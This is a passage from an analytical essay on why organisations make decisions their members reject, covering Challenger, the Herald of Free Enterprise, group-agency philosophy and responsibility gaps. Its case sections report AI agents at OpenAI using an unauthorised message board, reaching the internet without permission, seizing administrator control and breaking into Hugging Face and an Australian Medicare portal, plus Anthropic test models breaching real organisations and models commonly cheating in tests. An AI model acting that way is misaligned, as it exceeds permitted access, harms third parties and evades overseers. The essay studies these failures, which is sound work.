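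An investigator can separate these failures from divergence by asking four questions about a particular decision and a particular group of members.

1. Did the members know the facts?
2. Did they know one another's views?
3. Did the organisation follow its rules?
4. Would a secret vote of informed members have changed the decision?

The voters in the fourth question know everything that anyone in the organisation knew at the time, but nothing discovered later. If members already had the facts and would have voted against the decision, it was probably a case of divergence. If they would have opposed it only after hearing facts that a colleague had, the organisation lost information. If even informed members would have supported it, either they shared a mistake or nobody could have known better.

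| Explanation | Facts known? | Views known? | Rules followed? | Would the vote change the decision? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failure: scattered information | No | Yes, but they rest on partial facts | Usually | Yes | Pool facts before anyone states a preference |
| Ordinary failure: normalised deviance or groupthink | Mostly | Mostly | Usually | No | Outside review against the original limits |
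| Ordinary failure: normal accident | No | Makes no difference | Usually | No | Simpler systems and more time to react |
| Ordinary failure: broken rule or poor work | Varies | Makes no difference | Often not | Often | Check the work and enforce the rule |
| Votes on reasons | Yes | Only on each reason | Yes | Yes | Ask for an overall verdict as well |
| Roles and decision rules | Yes | Often not | Yes | Yes | Answer objections and have one person judge the whole |
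| Silence | Yes | No, unless people are silent only from fear | Yes | Yes | Secret polls and protected channels |
| Competition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not within one company, but yes across the industry | A verified agreement or a law |
| Control from above | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes among staff, no among those in control | Change who can decide or veto |

These are typical answers, and a real case may fit more than one row. A remedy can do harm if the diagnosis is wrong. In the example with scattered information, a secret poll would show all three reviewers in favour of the release and make everyone more confident in the mistake.

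### Challenger as a test case

On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, told NASA not to launch if the joints were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. The overnight forecast was well below freezing. NASA officials attacked the reasoning, and Thiokol's team left the teleconference for about half an hour to talk in private. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay. A senior manager then told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend the launch.

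The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol's management had gone against its engineers to accommodate a major customer. Several facts support this reading. The managers did not poll the engineers before reversing their advice. Boisjoly had warned in a memo six months earlier that the joint could fail and kill people. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new recommendation. Boisjoly also testified that NASA had expected the engineers to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. Perrow agreed with this reading, and criticised Vaughan for attributing to culture what he thought was an exercise of power.

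Other facts support Vaughan. Thiokol's engineers had themselves repeatedly accepted damaged rings on earlier flights. NASA had called off the launch the day before, because of a faulty hatch fitting and then high winds, so it was willing to delay for a problem it recognised. The engineers' case also looked weak that evening, since gas had leaked past the rings on one of the warmest flights as well as on the coldest. When the teleconference resumed and a NASA official asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke.

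NASA's own files held better evidence. The commission found damage on all four of the coldest flights but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest was about 1 in 300. The charts that evening left out most of the flights without damage, so nobody could see the pattern.

The test gives different results for different decisions. Flying with damaged rings in the early 1980s was mostly a shared mistake, and a secret vote of engineers would probably have approved it. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's managers knew their engineers' views and overruled them. A secret vote of those engineers would probably have stopped the company from recommending the launch. The senior NASA officials who gave final approval did not know that Thiokol's engineers had objected, which is an example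 of structural secrecy. Vaughan's account is therefore the better explanation of why the shuttle was still flying with that joint, and the commission's of why it flew that morning.

### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 also involved more than one decision. The most important was to resume cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before OpenAI's agents began to break into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes three earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced an alarm to a test in which agents were using the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of a shared software service. They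 took the service offline and rebuilt it before the tests resumed.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. If so, the answer to the first question is no for the people who mattered most, although colleagues had the facts. The decision to resume would then be an ordinary failure caused by scattered information. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is more critical, reporting that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

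Lost information can't explain the advice of 27 June, because the staff who gave it knew about the message board. They may have grown used to this kind of behaviour, which would be normalisation of deviance. OpenAI says cheating by models is common in training and testing, and someone who had seen many harmless cases could easily have taken this for another. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess, because the company has not published the staff's reasoning.

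Perrow's theory fits only half the case. Many agents shared a service that connected tests meant to be separate, which is the kind of unexpected interaction he described. But more than six weeks passed between the first warning and the break-in, so the company had plenty of time to intervene.

The other important decision was how closely to monitor the tests. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which republishes the New York Times report on the two employees who warned executives, adds that OpenAI introduced no further security measures in response. Employees said that Greg Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. A spokesman said the company takes all such concerns seriously. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii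 angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026), summarising a Reuters report, says that staff worries about security had reached executives and the board. These included frequent changes to internal testing tools without a careful security check.

On this evidence, the executives heard a warning and preferred to keep to the schedule. That is control from above, but two employees are too few to show that most staff, or even most of the security team, disagreed. The warning was about monitoring in general, and the reports do not establish that it mentioned communication between agents.

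The two decisions may be connected. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If the two employees were asking for similar monitoring, the leaders didn't know in July partly because of the earlier decision.

OpenAI's remedies mostly address ordinary organisational failures. The company is defining which behaviour staff must report to senior colleagues, which teams must join the response, and who can pause a test or approve resuming it. These rules could have brought the May observation to the leaders in July. They would do less about an executive who receives a warning and decides that the release date matters more.

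### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

Anthropic found a simpler failure when it checked its own tests after the news from OpenAI. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three real organisations during exercises run with a partner, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies the models did have access, and neither company knew.

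The earliest incident was in April, and Anthropic began its review on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, as soon as it saw signs that a model had reached the internet. This is unusually direct evidence on the fourth question, since the company changed course within hours of learning the facts. Stopping was easier than it would have been in April, because OpenAI's incident had already alerted everyone to the danger.

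Anthropic says the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure in the models' training. That seems right about the company's decisions, though it is Anthropic's own account. The company admits that it and Irregular could have checked the connections beforehand, monitored the tests as they ran and read the records more thoroughly. It is unclear whether most of the testing team had asked for these checks and managers had refused. If so, the missing checks would be a case of divergence.

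### The late notice to Australia

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing old test and training runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, it emailed an inbox for public tip-offs at the agency responsible for Medicare.

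OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and gave two reasons for the delay. The company had wanted to understand more before telling anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that staff also saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact technical counterparts.

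The first reason suggests a deliberate choice to wait, and the second resembles the narrow questions in the medication example. A security engineer asked to report a software flaw would naturally write to an inbox for software flaws, and perhaps nobody had the job of asking whether a senior executive should contact a foreign government.

The security team knew about the breach in August, but the public record doesn't establish when the executives learned of it or whether anyone argued for telling Australia sooner. OpenAI probably broke no clear reporting rule, because Australia was still considering whether to make such reports compulsory and the company was working out a voluntary standard. Kwon's regret in October doesn't show what people at OpenAI privately thought in August. Unless evidence of internal opposition appears, poor judgement is the best explanation.

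Later events support this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI now notifies affected organisations immediately. Kwon said the company had told the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. Probably nobody was determined to keep the delay, since it ended once the instructions changed, although public anger helped to end it.

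The Australian government was slow as well. Its staff first read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, confirmed the flaw after five days and told the prime minister's office after nine. This delay could have happened without anyone wanting it, because information often moves slowly when each level checks it before passing it up.

### Classifying the other cases

The same test gives these provisional answers for cases discussed earlier.

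| Case | Best reading of the public evidence |
|---|---|
| Herald of Free Enterprise | Ordinary failure through poor safety work |
| Makerere lawsuit | Divergence through silence, if members' later accounts are accurate |
| GPT-4o update | Ordinary failure of testing, unless most staff shared the testers' doubts |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | A delay with no known opposition from most members |
| OpenAI in November 2023 | Divergence between the board's decision and nearly all the staff, who got it reversed |
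| OpenAI departures of 2024 | Managers overruled a safety team, but the views of most staff are unknown |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Competition, by the company's own account, with staff views unknown |
| Staff letter of July 2026 | No company decision for the signers to reject |
| Dismissals at OpenAI | Too disputed to classify |
| Training pauses of 2026 | Deliberate restraint, with no sign that most members objected |

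Only two of the ten count as divergence, and one of those depends on people's memories. Divergence may be rare, but we can't tell from this count because most of these companies have never published what their members privately thought.

### Where the line blurs

Silence can cause either kind of failure. Suppose a tester sees an agent trying to get past a security control and says nothing because she is afraid of her manager. If nobody else saw it, her colleagues approve the release without knowing about it, which is an ordinary failure. If all her colleagues saw it too and are equally afraid, they approve a release that they all reject, which is divergence. A protected reporting channel could help in both cases.

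After their dismissal, Korbak and colleagues warned OpenAI's oversight bodies about both effects. They argued that safety staff see risks before anyone else and need to be free to disagree and to consult outside experts. If their former colleagues are as afraid as the group claims, they may withhold facts as well as opinions from the company.

An organisation can also choose not to know something. Executives who refuse to pay for monitoring can later say truthfully that they did not know what their models were doing. If an accident follows, it will look like a case of lost information, but the executives may have rejected monitoring against the advice of most of their staff. An investigator should therefore ask the four questions about that decision too.

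The fourth question has its own weakness, because nobody held the vote. After an accident, people tend to think they would have predicted it. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff told people how a historical event had ended and asked how likely they would have thought that ending beforehand. They gave higher estimates than people who had not been told. Interviews after a disaster will therefore make members seem more opposed to the decision than they were, and divergence seem more common than it is.

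### The records an outsider needs

Outsiders could use messages, minutes and votes to answer the four questions, but they rarely see them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported on the Hugging Face incident for METR and Redwood Research after a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July. The terms of their investigation excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation, so they had little chance to learn who knew what in May. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they said it had removed nothing important beyond what they noted.

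The Indian Express article *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* emphasised that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the arrangement. Wijk and colleagues thought the exercise set an excellent precedent and were grateful for more than a thousand unredacted records of what the agents did. Both accounts can be true, because those records, though excellent evidence about the agents, contain almost no evidence about the managers.

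Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's own report contained essentially no employee reasoning. The report gives the on-call advice of 27 June in one sentence, without the reasons for it or any objections to it. According to Hindustan Times, METR said OpenAI also redacted some of the findings from a later trial of embedded assessments.

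A developer could fix much of this with little effort. Whenever staff decide to continue or resume a test after an alarm, each person involved could spend two minutes privately writing down what they know, whether they agree and what they think their colleagues believe. The company would keep the dated answers sealed unless something went wrong, then give them to an outside investigator. Some employees would write defensively, and company lawyers might not want such a file to exist. But the investigator could use these records, written before anyone knew how the test would end, to answer the first two questions directly and come close to answering the fourth.

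## Whether an organisation is an agent in its own right

An investigator with private records of this kind for the safety panel of Ana, Ben and Chloe would know what each of them thought about the capability tests, the safeguards and the monitoring, and which rule turned their votes into a decision to release the model. Philosophers disagree about whether those records would be complete. Realists about group agency think they would leave out the fact that the company itself judged the model safe and acted on that judgement. Individualists think the members, their votes and the rule are all there is, and that "the company judged" is only a shorter way of describing them.

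### The case for group agents

List defines an agent as anything that has beliefs about how things are (representation), has goals for how they should be (motivation), and can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with its beliefs (action). A thermostat meets all three conditions in a very simple way, since it registers the temperature, has a target and turns the heating on or off. A company with sales forecasts, a revenue target and a budget can do much more. List thinks it should be fairly uncontroversial that some organisations are agents.

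List uses an argument from science against the possible objection that people merely talk about companies as if they had beliefs. If scientists can't explain something's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, he argues, we have reason to believe it really has that property. We often believe in physical forces on the same grounds. Economists explain what firms do by assuming that each one maximises its expected profit given its beliefs about the market, and game theorists often treated the United States and the Soviet Union as rational players in the Cold War. List considers such reasons provisional, because other considerations could defeat them.

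The argument depends on whether scientists need to treat groups as agents or merely find it convenient. An economist can also model a firm's owners, managers and staff separately, and anyone studying divergence usually has to.

Pettit gives a reason why describing the members might not be enough. Anything with beliefs and intentions must keep them reasonably consistent, for example by giving up a belief when the evidence contradicts it. Because of the discursive dilemma, a group that took the majority's view on every question would risk contradicting itself. To stay consistent, a group must sometimes depart from its majority, and then nobody can work out its view on a question just by counting the members who share it.

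His clearest example is the three employees whose votes commit them to giving up a pay rise to buy electrical protection, although all of them oppose the sacrifice. As soon as they have voted on the reasons, the chair can announce that the group intends to give up the pay rise, even though no employee intends this yet. The employees later form the intention to play their part because the group has decided. Pettit concludes that the group's intention helps to cause the members' intentions and does not consist of them.

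Pettit denies that this is mysterious. Exact copies of the three employees, with the same judgements and the same willingness to follow the procedure, would reach the same group decision. Groups have no perception or memory of their own, and he calls them persons "of a bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety". He still counts them as persons because they make commitments in words and others can criticise them for breaking those commitments.

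Most employees of an AI developer never vote on a release. Pettit says people can endorse a procedure or a result without voting, if they have the power to leave or object and don't use it. That endorsement is weak when someone could lose their shares by leaving or their job by objecting.

### Whether companies are moral agents

Some realists also hold that companies can do right and wrong. In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), French used his account of companies' internal decision structures to argue that they can be responsible for what they do and can have the rights and duties of moral persons.

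David Copp (2006) argued from the claim that a collective can have a duty that none of its members has. For example, a company might owe compensation to people it has harmed, even if every current member joined later and owes them nothing personally. If only agents can have duties, the company must be an agent. An individualist could reply that the duty belongs to the current directors, who ought to spend the company's money on compensation.

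Another objection is that companies are puppets controlled by other people. In *The free will of corporations* (2014), Kendy Hess replied that some companies act from motives of their own and therefore have free will.

The lack of consciousness is a harder problem. List thinks a company can be a moral agent if its procedures let it judge what is right and act accordingly, but that it has no conscious experience. He infers that companies do not matter for their own sake and should have only the rights that serve people, which contradicts French. *Phenomenal consciousness, collective mentality, and collective moral responsibility* goes further and concludes that collectives can't be morally responsible because they have no minds.

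Stephanie Collins tries to solve this problem in *Organizations as Wrongdoers* (2023). She accepts that blame requires an awareness of oneself as a moral agent. But she treats members as physical parts of the organisation, so under certain conditions a member's awareness is the organisation's own. If she is right, companies can be blameworthy, but only because they have conscious members.

### The case against

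Anthony Quinton defended the summativist view of group belief in 1975. In his example, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most industrial workers are determined to resist it. This view suits a social class, which has no procedure for making decisions, but not the three employees, whose group decides on a sacrifice that none of them supports.

Kirk Ludwig's individualism can account for that case. According to *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, he holds that members of a voting group have a conditional intention to support whichever option the majority chooses. Similarly, we can say that each of the three employees intends to give up the pay rise if the votes on the reasons require it, which they then do. Pettit is right that nobody wanted the sacrifice beforehand, but everybody had already accepted the procedure. This makes divergence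 easy to describe, because people can judge a course wrong and still intend to support it once the procedure has selected it.

In *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017), Ludwig explains talk about companies through roles whose functions people collectively accept, an explanation that doesn't require a company to have a mind. When Dana signed the release form in the earlier example, her signature counted as the company's decision because her colleagues accepted that the vice-president for product decides on releases.

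Flanagan's *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?* (2017) agrees with List and Pettit that the rules people actually use to combine members' opinions can't guarantee decisions that fit the group's reasons. List and Pettit infer that some group intentions do not follow from members' attitudes by any rule. Flanagan replies that we could not identify such an intention. We can learn what a person intends by asking them, without knowing anything about their neurons, but a company can't speak for itself. Its spokesperson repeats what someone else said, and to check it we have to go back to what the members decided and the rule for combining their decisions. He concludes that we can identify a group's intention only if a rule determines it, and so some group intentions will conflict with the group's own reasons.

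Flanagan thinks groups must still meet minimal conditions of rationality, such as not preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But their decisions need not follow from their beliefs as a rational person's would. He points out that lawyers already accept a court's majority verdict even when the majority's views on the reasons conflict with it.

One difficulty for Flanagan is that a premise-based procedure keeps a group's decisions consistent with its reasons. He doesn't count the result as fully rational, because the group applies a fixed rule instead of reflecting on which judgement to give up. This seems too strict, since people often follow fixed rules without being irrational. Outsiders can also infer a company's plans from its behaviour. If a developer books advertising and rents extra servers for October, we can infer that it plans a launch even if we don't know how anyone voted. Flanagan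 could reply that these are acts of employees, and that we need the company's rules to know which of their acts count as the company's.

*Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (Townsend, 2013) questions whether a divided group contradicts itself. In its example, a television station asks three viewers whether Olympic diving should replace one of two programmes. Two want the diving, two want to keep the first programme and two want to keep the second. The viewers aren't irrational, because each majority is a different pair of people. If we call a court irrational for the same pattern of votes, we seem to already assume that the court is a single thing with views of its own.

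Pettit can answer that the judges share a purpose, so each has a personal reason to want consistent rulings. Townsend thinks this may explain why members feel pressure to reason as a group, but he doubts that a group could respond to the pressure without already being an agent. He suggests tentatively that a group's status as a person depends partly on whether other people recognise it as one.

His doubt may be too strong. List distinguishes group agency from joint action, in which several people carry out a shared plan, such as moving furniture downstairs. Three people could adopt a voting procedure through joint action, as individuals, and if the realists are right, a group agent would exist once they started to follow it.

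### How later judges treat a divided Supreme Court

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* also reports a test of realism using rulings of the US Supreme Court, whose justices publish their votes and reasons. In a 1949 case, five of the nine justices upheld a law that let residents of the District of Columbia sue people from the states in federal court. Three of the five relied on Congress's power over the District, and the other two held that the District counted as a state, but a majority of the Court rejected each argument. Flanagan quotes a dissenting justice's complaint that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result".

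Five justices therefore agreed that such lawsuits were allowed, but not on why. The researchers reasoned that if people regard the Court as a rational agent, they must attribute a complete set of reasons to it. Later judges should then treat the argument for a holding as no less authoritative than the holding itself. If the Court's view is only what most justices think, the holding should carry more weight than the argument, because only the holding has majority support.

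The researchers looked for decisions in which a majority agreed on a holding but split over the argument for it. They found 16, using an existing list of 146 discursive dilemmas and a search by OpenAI's o3 model that they checked by hand. Two were too recent for the citation database, which left 14. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5, classified later courts' references to each holding and argument as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers excluded the neutral references and calculated average scores for the majority holding, the plurality's argument (from the opinion that announced the result) and the concurrence's argument (from justices who reached the same result differently).

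| Majority holding compared with | Higher score | Lower score | Tied | Median difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality's argument | 9 cases | 3 cases | 2 cases | 0.034 |
| Concurrence's argument | 11 cases | 2 cases | 1 case | 0.030 |

These differences are small enough that errors by GPT-5 could matter. If a positive reference scores 1 and a negative one −1, a difference of 0.034 is less than two percentage points in the share of positive references.

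The statistical evidence is also mixed. For the plurality's argument, the probability of a result at least this favourable occurring by chance is about 4 per cent on a test that uses the size of each difference, and 7 per cent on a simpler test that counts only wins and losses. For the concurrence's argument, it is about 1 per cent on both tests.

The majority holding scored higher than both arguments in only seven of the 14 cases. That is exactly half, so it failed the researchers' test of whether the share was significantly more than half. A third would be a fairer benchmark for their hypothesis, because the majority holding would come first in about a third of cases if later judges treated all three alike. It would then come first in seven or more of 14 cases about 15 per cent of the time, so the result supports the hypothesis only weakly.

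They conclude that later judges attribute to the Court what most of its members supported. In their view, the discursive dilemma raises questions about how to design institutions but gives no reason to believe in group minds.

A realist could accept the finding but reject this conclusion. American judges learn that a binding precedent needs five votes, so they would give more weight to the majority's holding whether or not they thought of the Court as an agent.

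It is also unclear whether Pettit's theory predicts equal treatment. The researchers rely partly on his view that a group's spokespeople have authority to say what the group intends, and they treat the plurality as the Court's spokespeople. But most justices did not support the plurality's argument, so the Court would not have adopted it by voting on the reasons either.

Pettit could add that a court that leaves its reasons in conflict is not acting as a group agent in that case, while a company that adopts a single justification and keeps to it might be. But unless realists say in advance which organisations qualify as agents, they can dismiss any evidence against their view by saying that the group wasn't really an agent.

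### What the two sides can agree on

Realists and individualists can accept all five of the mechanisms that produce divergence or something like it. They describe them differently.

| Mechanism | A realist's description | An individualist's description |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on reasons | The company judged the model safe, although no member thought it should be released | The members accepted a procedure, and their votes on the reasons led to a release |
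| Roles and decision rules | The company decided when Dana signed | Dana signed, and her colleagues accept that her signature settles the matter |
| Silence | The company acted on a false belief that its members agreed | The members misjudged or feared one another and kept quiet |
| Competition | Each company raced because it expected its rival to race | The people running each company expected to lose by slowing |
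| Control from above | The company adopted the chief executive's plan | The chief executive had the power to overrule the others |

The remedies, a secret poll or an extra question about the overall verdict, also work equally well whether or not the company has a mind.

A realist's description can still be useful when nobody knows what the members think. Suppose a panel of three uses the premise-based procedure with three premises. There are 64 combinations of individual opinions that lead to a release. In 42 of them, most members think the release is wrong, including six where all of them do. Someone who knows only that the company accepted all three premises can predict the release without knowing which combination occurred. Pettit has compared this to explaining a person's actions by their beliefs instead of their neurons. An individualist can answer that the majority for each premise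 is also a fact about the members, though a less detailed one.

The dispute matters more for blame. If an investigator clears every individual, there is nobody left to blame unless companies themselves can do wrong.

### Anthropic's change of policy

The two sides would also disagree about how to describe Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause. A realist could say that Anthropic wanted to keep doing safety research at the frontier, believed that a unilateral pause would prevent this, and so made its commitments conditional. An individualist would say that executives proposed the change and directors approved it, perhaps because each expected a unilateral pause to do more harm than good.

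The published policy supports the realist's description, because it gives those reasons. But the directors need not all have shared them. One might have worried about investors, another might have disliked the old wording, and a third might have found the published argument convincing. "Anthropic believed" would then describe the document they approved rather than what most of them thought. Pettit could still call the published view the company's belief if the company went on to act on it.

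Suppose all of Anthropic's close competitors adopt strong safety measures, so that the new policy requires the company to delay a model until it can match them, but most directors would privately prefer to release it. Neither choice would settle whether Anthropic is an agent in its own right, because realists and individualists can explain both. If the company delays the model, a realist will say that Anthropic kept its commitment, and an individualist will say that the directors intended to follow the policy even when they disliked the result. If the board rewrites the policy and releases the model, a realist will say that Anthropic changed its mind, which Pettit allows as long as it doesn't become a habit, and an individualist will say that the directors' intentions changed.

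The individualist's description is the better place to start for studying divergence. It identifies the people who could have decided otherwise, and it doesn't suggest that most of Anthropic's staff agreed with the change, since nobody outside the company knows whether they did. "Anthropic wanted this" is more useful to a rival or regulator trying to predict what the company will do in five years, when some of the directors may have left and the policy may still be in force.

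## Who is responsible for a decision that members rejected

Describing a decision in terms of the people who made it shows who could have decided otherwise, but not how much blame each deserves. British prosecutors and judges faced that problem after the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank off Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987.

### The case of the Herald

The ferry had left port with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck and the ship capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep. The captain did not ask whether the ship was ready, and his chief officer reported nothing. UK P&I Club's *The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise* explains that all the ferry's previous captains had worked in the same way, with the approval of the company's senior captain. The company's standing orders did not mention the doors, and its ferries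 had left port with bow or stern doors open at least five times before.

The judge who led the inquiry singled out three crew members for blame, but he also accused the owners of "staggering complacency", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Blames ‘Sloppiness’ in Ferry Wreck*. Prosecutors charged the company and seven employees with manslaughter, as The Independent's *When Tragedy Strikes, Who Is to Blame?* recounts. The charges alleged an "obvious" risk that the ferry would sail with its doors open and capsize. The trial judge objected, "It was not obvious to any of these people until it happened to them", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*. The trial collapsed in 1990 after 27 days, and all seven employees went free.

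List quotes a legal commentator who gave a different reason, that the need to find a guilty individual stopped the court from giving any weight to the company's sloppiness. The two explanations are compatible. At the time, an English court could convict a company of manslaughter only if someone senior enough to represent it was personally guilty. Once the judge decided that the danger had not been obvious to any of the accused, the court could not convict the company. The earlier sailings may have made the danger less obvious because they had ended safely.

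The prosecution still set a precedent for charging companies with manslaughter in England, according to Commercial Motor's *Disaster at sea*. Under an act passed in 2007, a jury can convict an organisation for the way its senior managers ran it, without first finding one of those managers guilty.

### What a responsibility gap proves

A responsibility gap occurs when individuals deserve less blame in total than a harm seems to warrant. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, discusses two possible examples, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and a passenger plane crash on Mount Erebus in Antarctica. Some people were responsible for each disaster, but their combined responsibility seems too small, and many people want someone to apologise or face a penalty for the remaining responsibility.

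List thinks that companies can be responsible in their own right, but he does not think this follows from the fact that blaming only individuals would sometimes leave nobody to blame. Even if such gaps are undesirable, they may simply be an unfortunate fact about morality. List imagines an unforeseeable flow of pedestrians that causes a stampede in a town centre. People are hurt although the pedestrians, the police and the local government all behaved properly, and the wish to blame somebody does not make the crowd responsible.

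A gap may still mean that our theory of blame needs revising. List credits the philosopher Hein Duijf with identifying several possible revisions. We could deny that the gap exists, hold individuals to a different standard, or accept that companies can be blameworthy too. Szigeti defends the first option in *Are Individualist Accounts of Collective Responsibility Morally Deficient?*, arguing that once we have counted the culpable wrongdoing of individuals, no blame is missing, however terrible the harm. For the Herald, a stricter standard for managers looks at least as promising. They could have asked what might happen if a ferry kept sailing with its doors open, and blaming them for not asking would close much of the gap.

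AI systems may create another kind of gap. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, traces the term "responsibility gap" to Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that it is hard to hold manufacturers responsible for a learning machine whose behaviour they can't foresee. Krook thinks AI agents make this harder, because the law does not recognise software as having a guilty mind and several people may have given an agent instructions. The break-in at Hugging Face fits this description only partly. OpenAI's staff may not have foreseen that particular attack, but in May they had seen agents reach the internet without permission, so something similar was foreseeable when the company resumed its tests in July.

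### Whether an AI developer is fit to take the blame

List sets three conditions for holding anyone responsible, whether a person or a company.

The first condition is moral agency, the capacity to judge what is right and act accordingly. Many animals pursue goals without having this capacity. A frontier developer's procedures seem to provide it, because its safety framework sets standards, staff apply them to each model, and an executive or the board can stop a release. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that such judgements can change what a developer does. Individualists will say that only people made these judgements, but if any company is a moral agent, a developer that follows its own framework is a good candidate.

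The second condition is that the company must have the facts it needs to assess its choice, or at least reasonable access to them. OpenAI's leaders could have learned about the agents' message board from their colleagues, and Anthropic admits that it could have checked whether its test models had internet access, so neither company could use ignorance as a complete excuse.

The third is free choice. The company must have had alternatives, and its own decision must have made the difference to what it did. Executives may object that competition left them no choice, but the pauses of 2026 make that hard to believe, at least for the leading companies and for delays of a few weeks. A developer that paused for two years might lose its place at the frontier, and we usually blame people less for avoiding a very large sacrifice. The company would still bear some blame, because it could have paused.

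### How individuals share the blame

Holding a company responsible does not clear the people in it. People can bear responsibility in any of List's three roles (enacting, authorising and designing) if they act knowingly and voluntarily. In the earlier example of a model that encouraged people to stop taking their medication, Dana authorised the release, the launch manager enacted it, and whoever wrote the review form designed the process. All four people involved knew about the problem. Dana deserves the most blame because she could have refused to sign. The testing lead and the lawyer answered their questions truthfully, but either could have emailed Dana.

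*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes several meanings of "responsible" that people often confuse in such cases. The launch manager is causally responsible for the release, but her role made her responsible only for the servers. Whether she is legally liable depends on the law, and whether she is morally responsible depends on what she knew and could have done. Porter and colleagues also argue that companies should not give people roles that conflict with their other duties, as when an engineer's duty to deliver on time conflicts with a duty to make the product acceptably safe. If the engineer has to choose between the two, whoever designed the job shares the blame for a bad choice.

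List doesn't expect the members' shares of responsibility to add up to the company's. He compares the company to a person and its members to parts of the body. The visual cortex and the muscles contribute to what a person does, but the person acts. One objection is that Dana, unlike a muscle, can refuse. List replies that even if a device that was itself an agent did the work of a body part, the action would still belong to the person. He may be right about whose action it is, but the device would surely bear some responsibility too.

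### Seven votes to two

Suppose a board of nine approves a dangerous release by seven votes to two. Each of the seven can truthfully say, "My vote made no difference," because the release would have passed without it. If people are responsible only for the difference they make, nobody on the board is responsible. More people can use this excuse as support grows. All nine could use it after a unanimous vote, but none of the five supporters could use it after a vote of five to four, because the release needed every one of their votes.

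List recommends a subtler test, which lawyers use when several causes are each enough to produce a result. An act counts as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). Five votes are enough to approve the release, and in any group of five supporters, each vote is necessary because the other four would not be enough. Each of the seven supporters belongs to at least one such group, so all seven helped cause the release. The two opponents belong to none.

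The NESS test identifies causes, but many people who help cause an outcome are not to blame for it. A director who relied on a falsified test report contributed just as much as one who knew the truth. The engineers who trained the model also count as causes, since there would have been nothing to release without them. The test rules out a bad excuse for the seven directors, but we still have to ask what each of them knew and what else they could have done.

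### When every member opposed the result

The NESS test seems less helpful for the safety panel of Ana, Ben and Chloe, none of whom voted for the release itself. Pettit argued that a group in this position can be responsible for a decision even when none of its members is.

Braham and van Hees disagree in *Voids or Fragmentation*. They hold a person responsible for an outcome if the person is capable of acting responsibly, helped to cause the outcome, and had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. Ana's two yes votes helped two of the criteria to pass. She could have made the release less likely by voting no on everything, and so could Ben and Chloe. All three are responsible, unless morality forbids them to vote against a criterion they believe the model meets. Such a prohibition would create a gap in responsibility, which Braham and van Hees call a normative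 void, but they think strategic voting is often reasonable.

Their solution is awkward for a safety panel because it would put a false finding on record. Ana could instead have voted honestly on the criteria and then told the executives that she opposed the release. If objecting had a fair chance of stopping the release, she shares responsibility for it because she didn't try. If the company's rules gave her no way to object, more of the blame belongs to whoever wrote them.

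Braham and van Hees also describe epistemic voids, in which each person has a justified but false belief and so sees no need to act differently. They consider both kinds of void unlikely in committees but harder to dismiss elsewhere. In their example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. Each goes to one of two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Neither had a better option, so neither is responsible for the failed meeting. Two safety teams that each wait for the other to raise an alarm do have a better option, because either could make a phone call.

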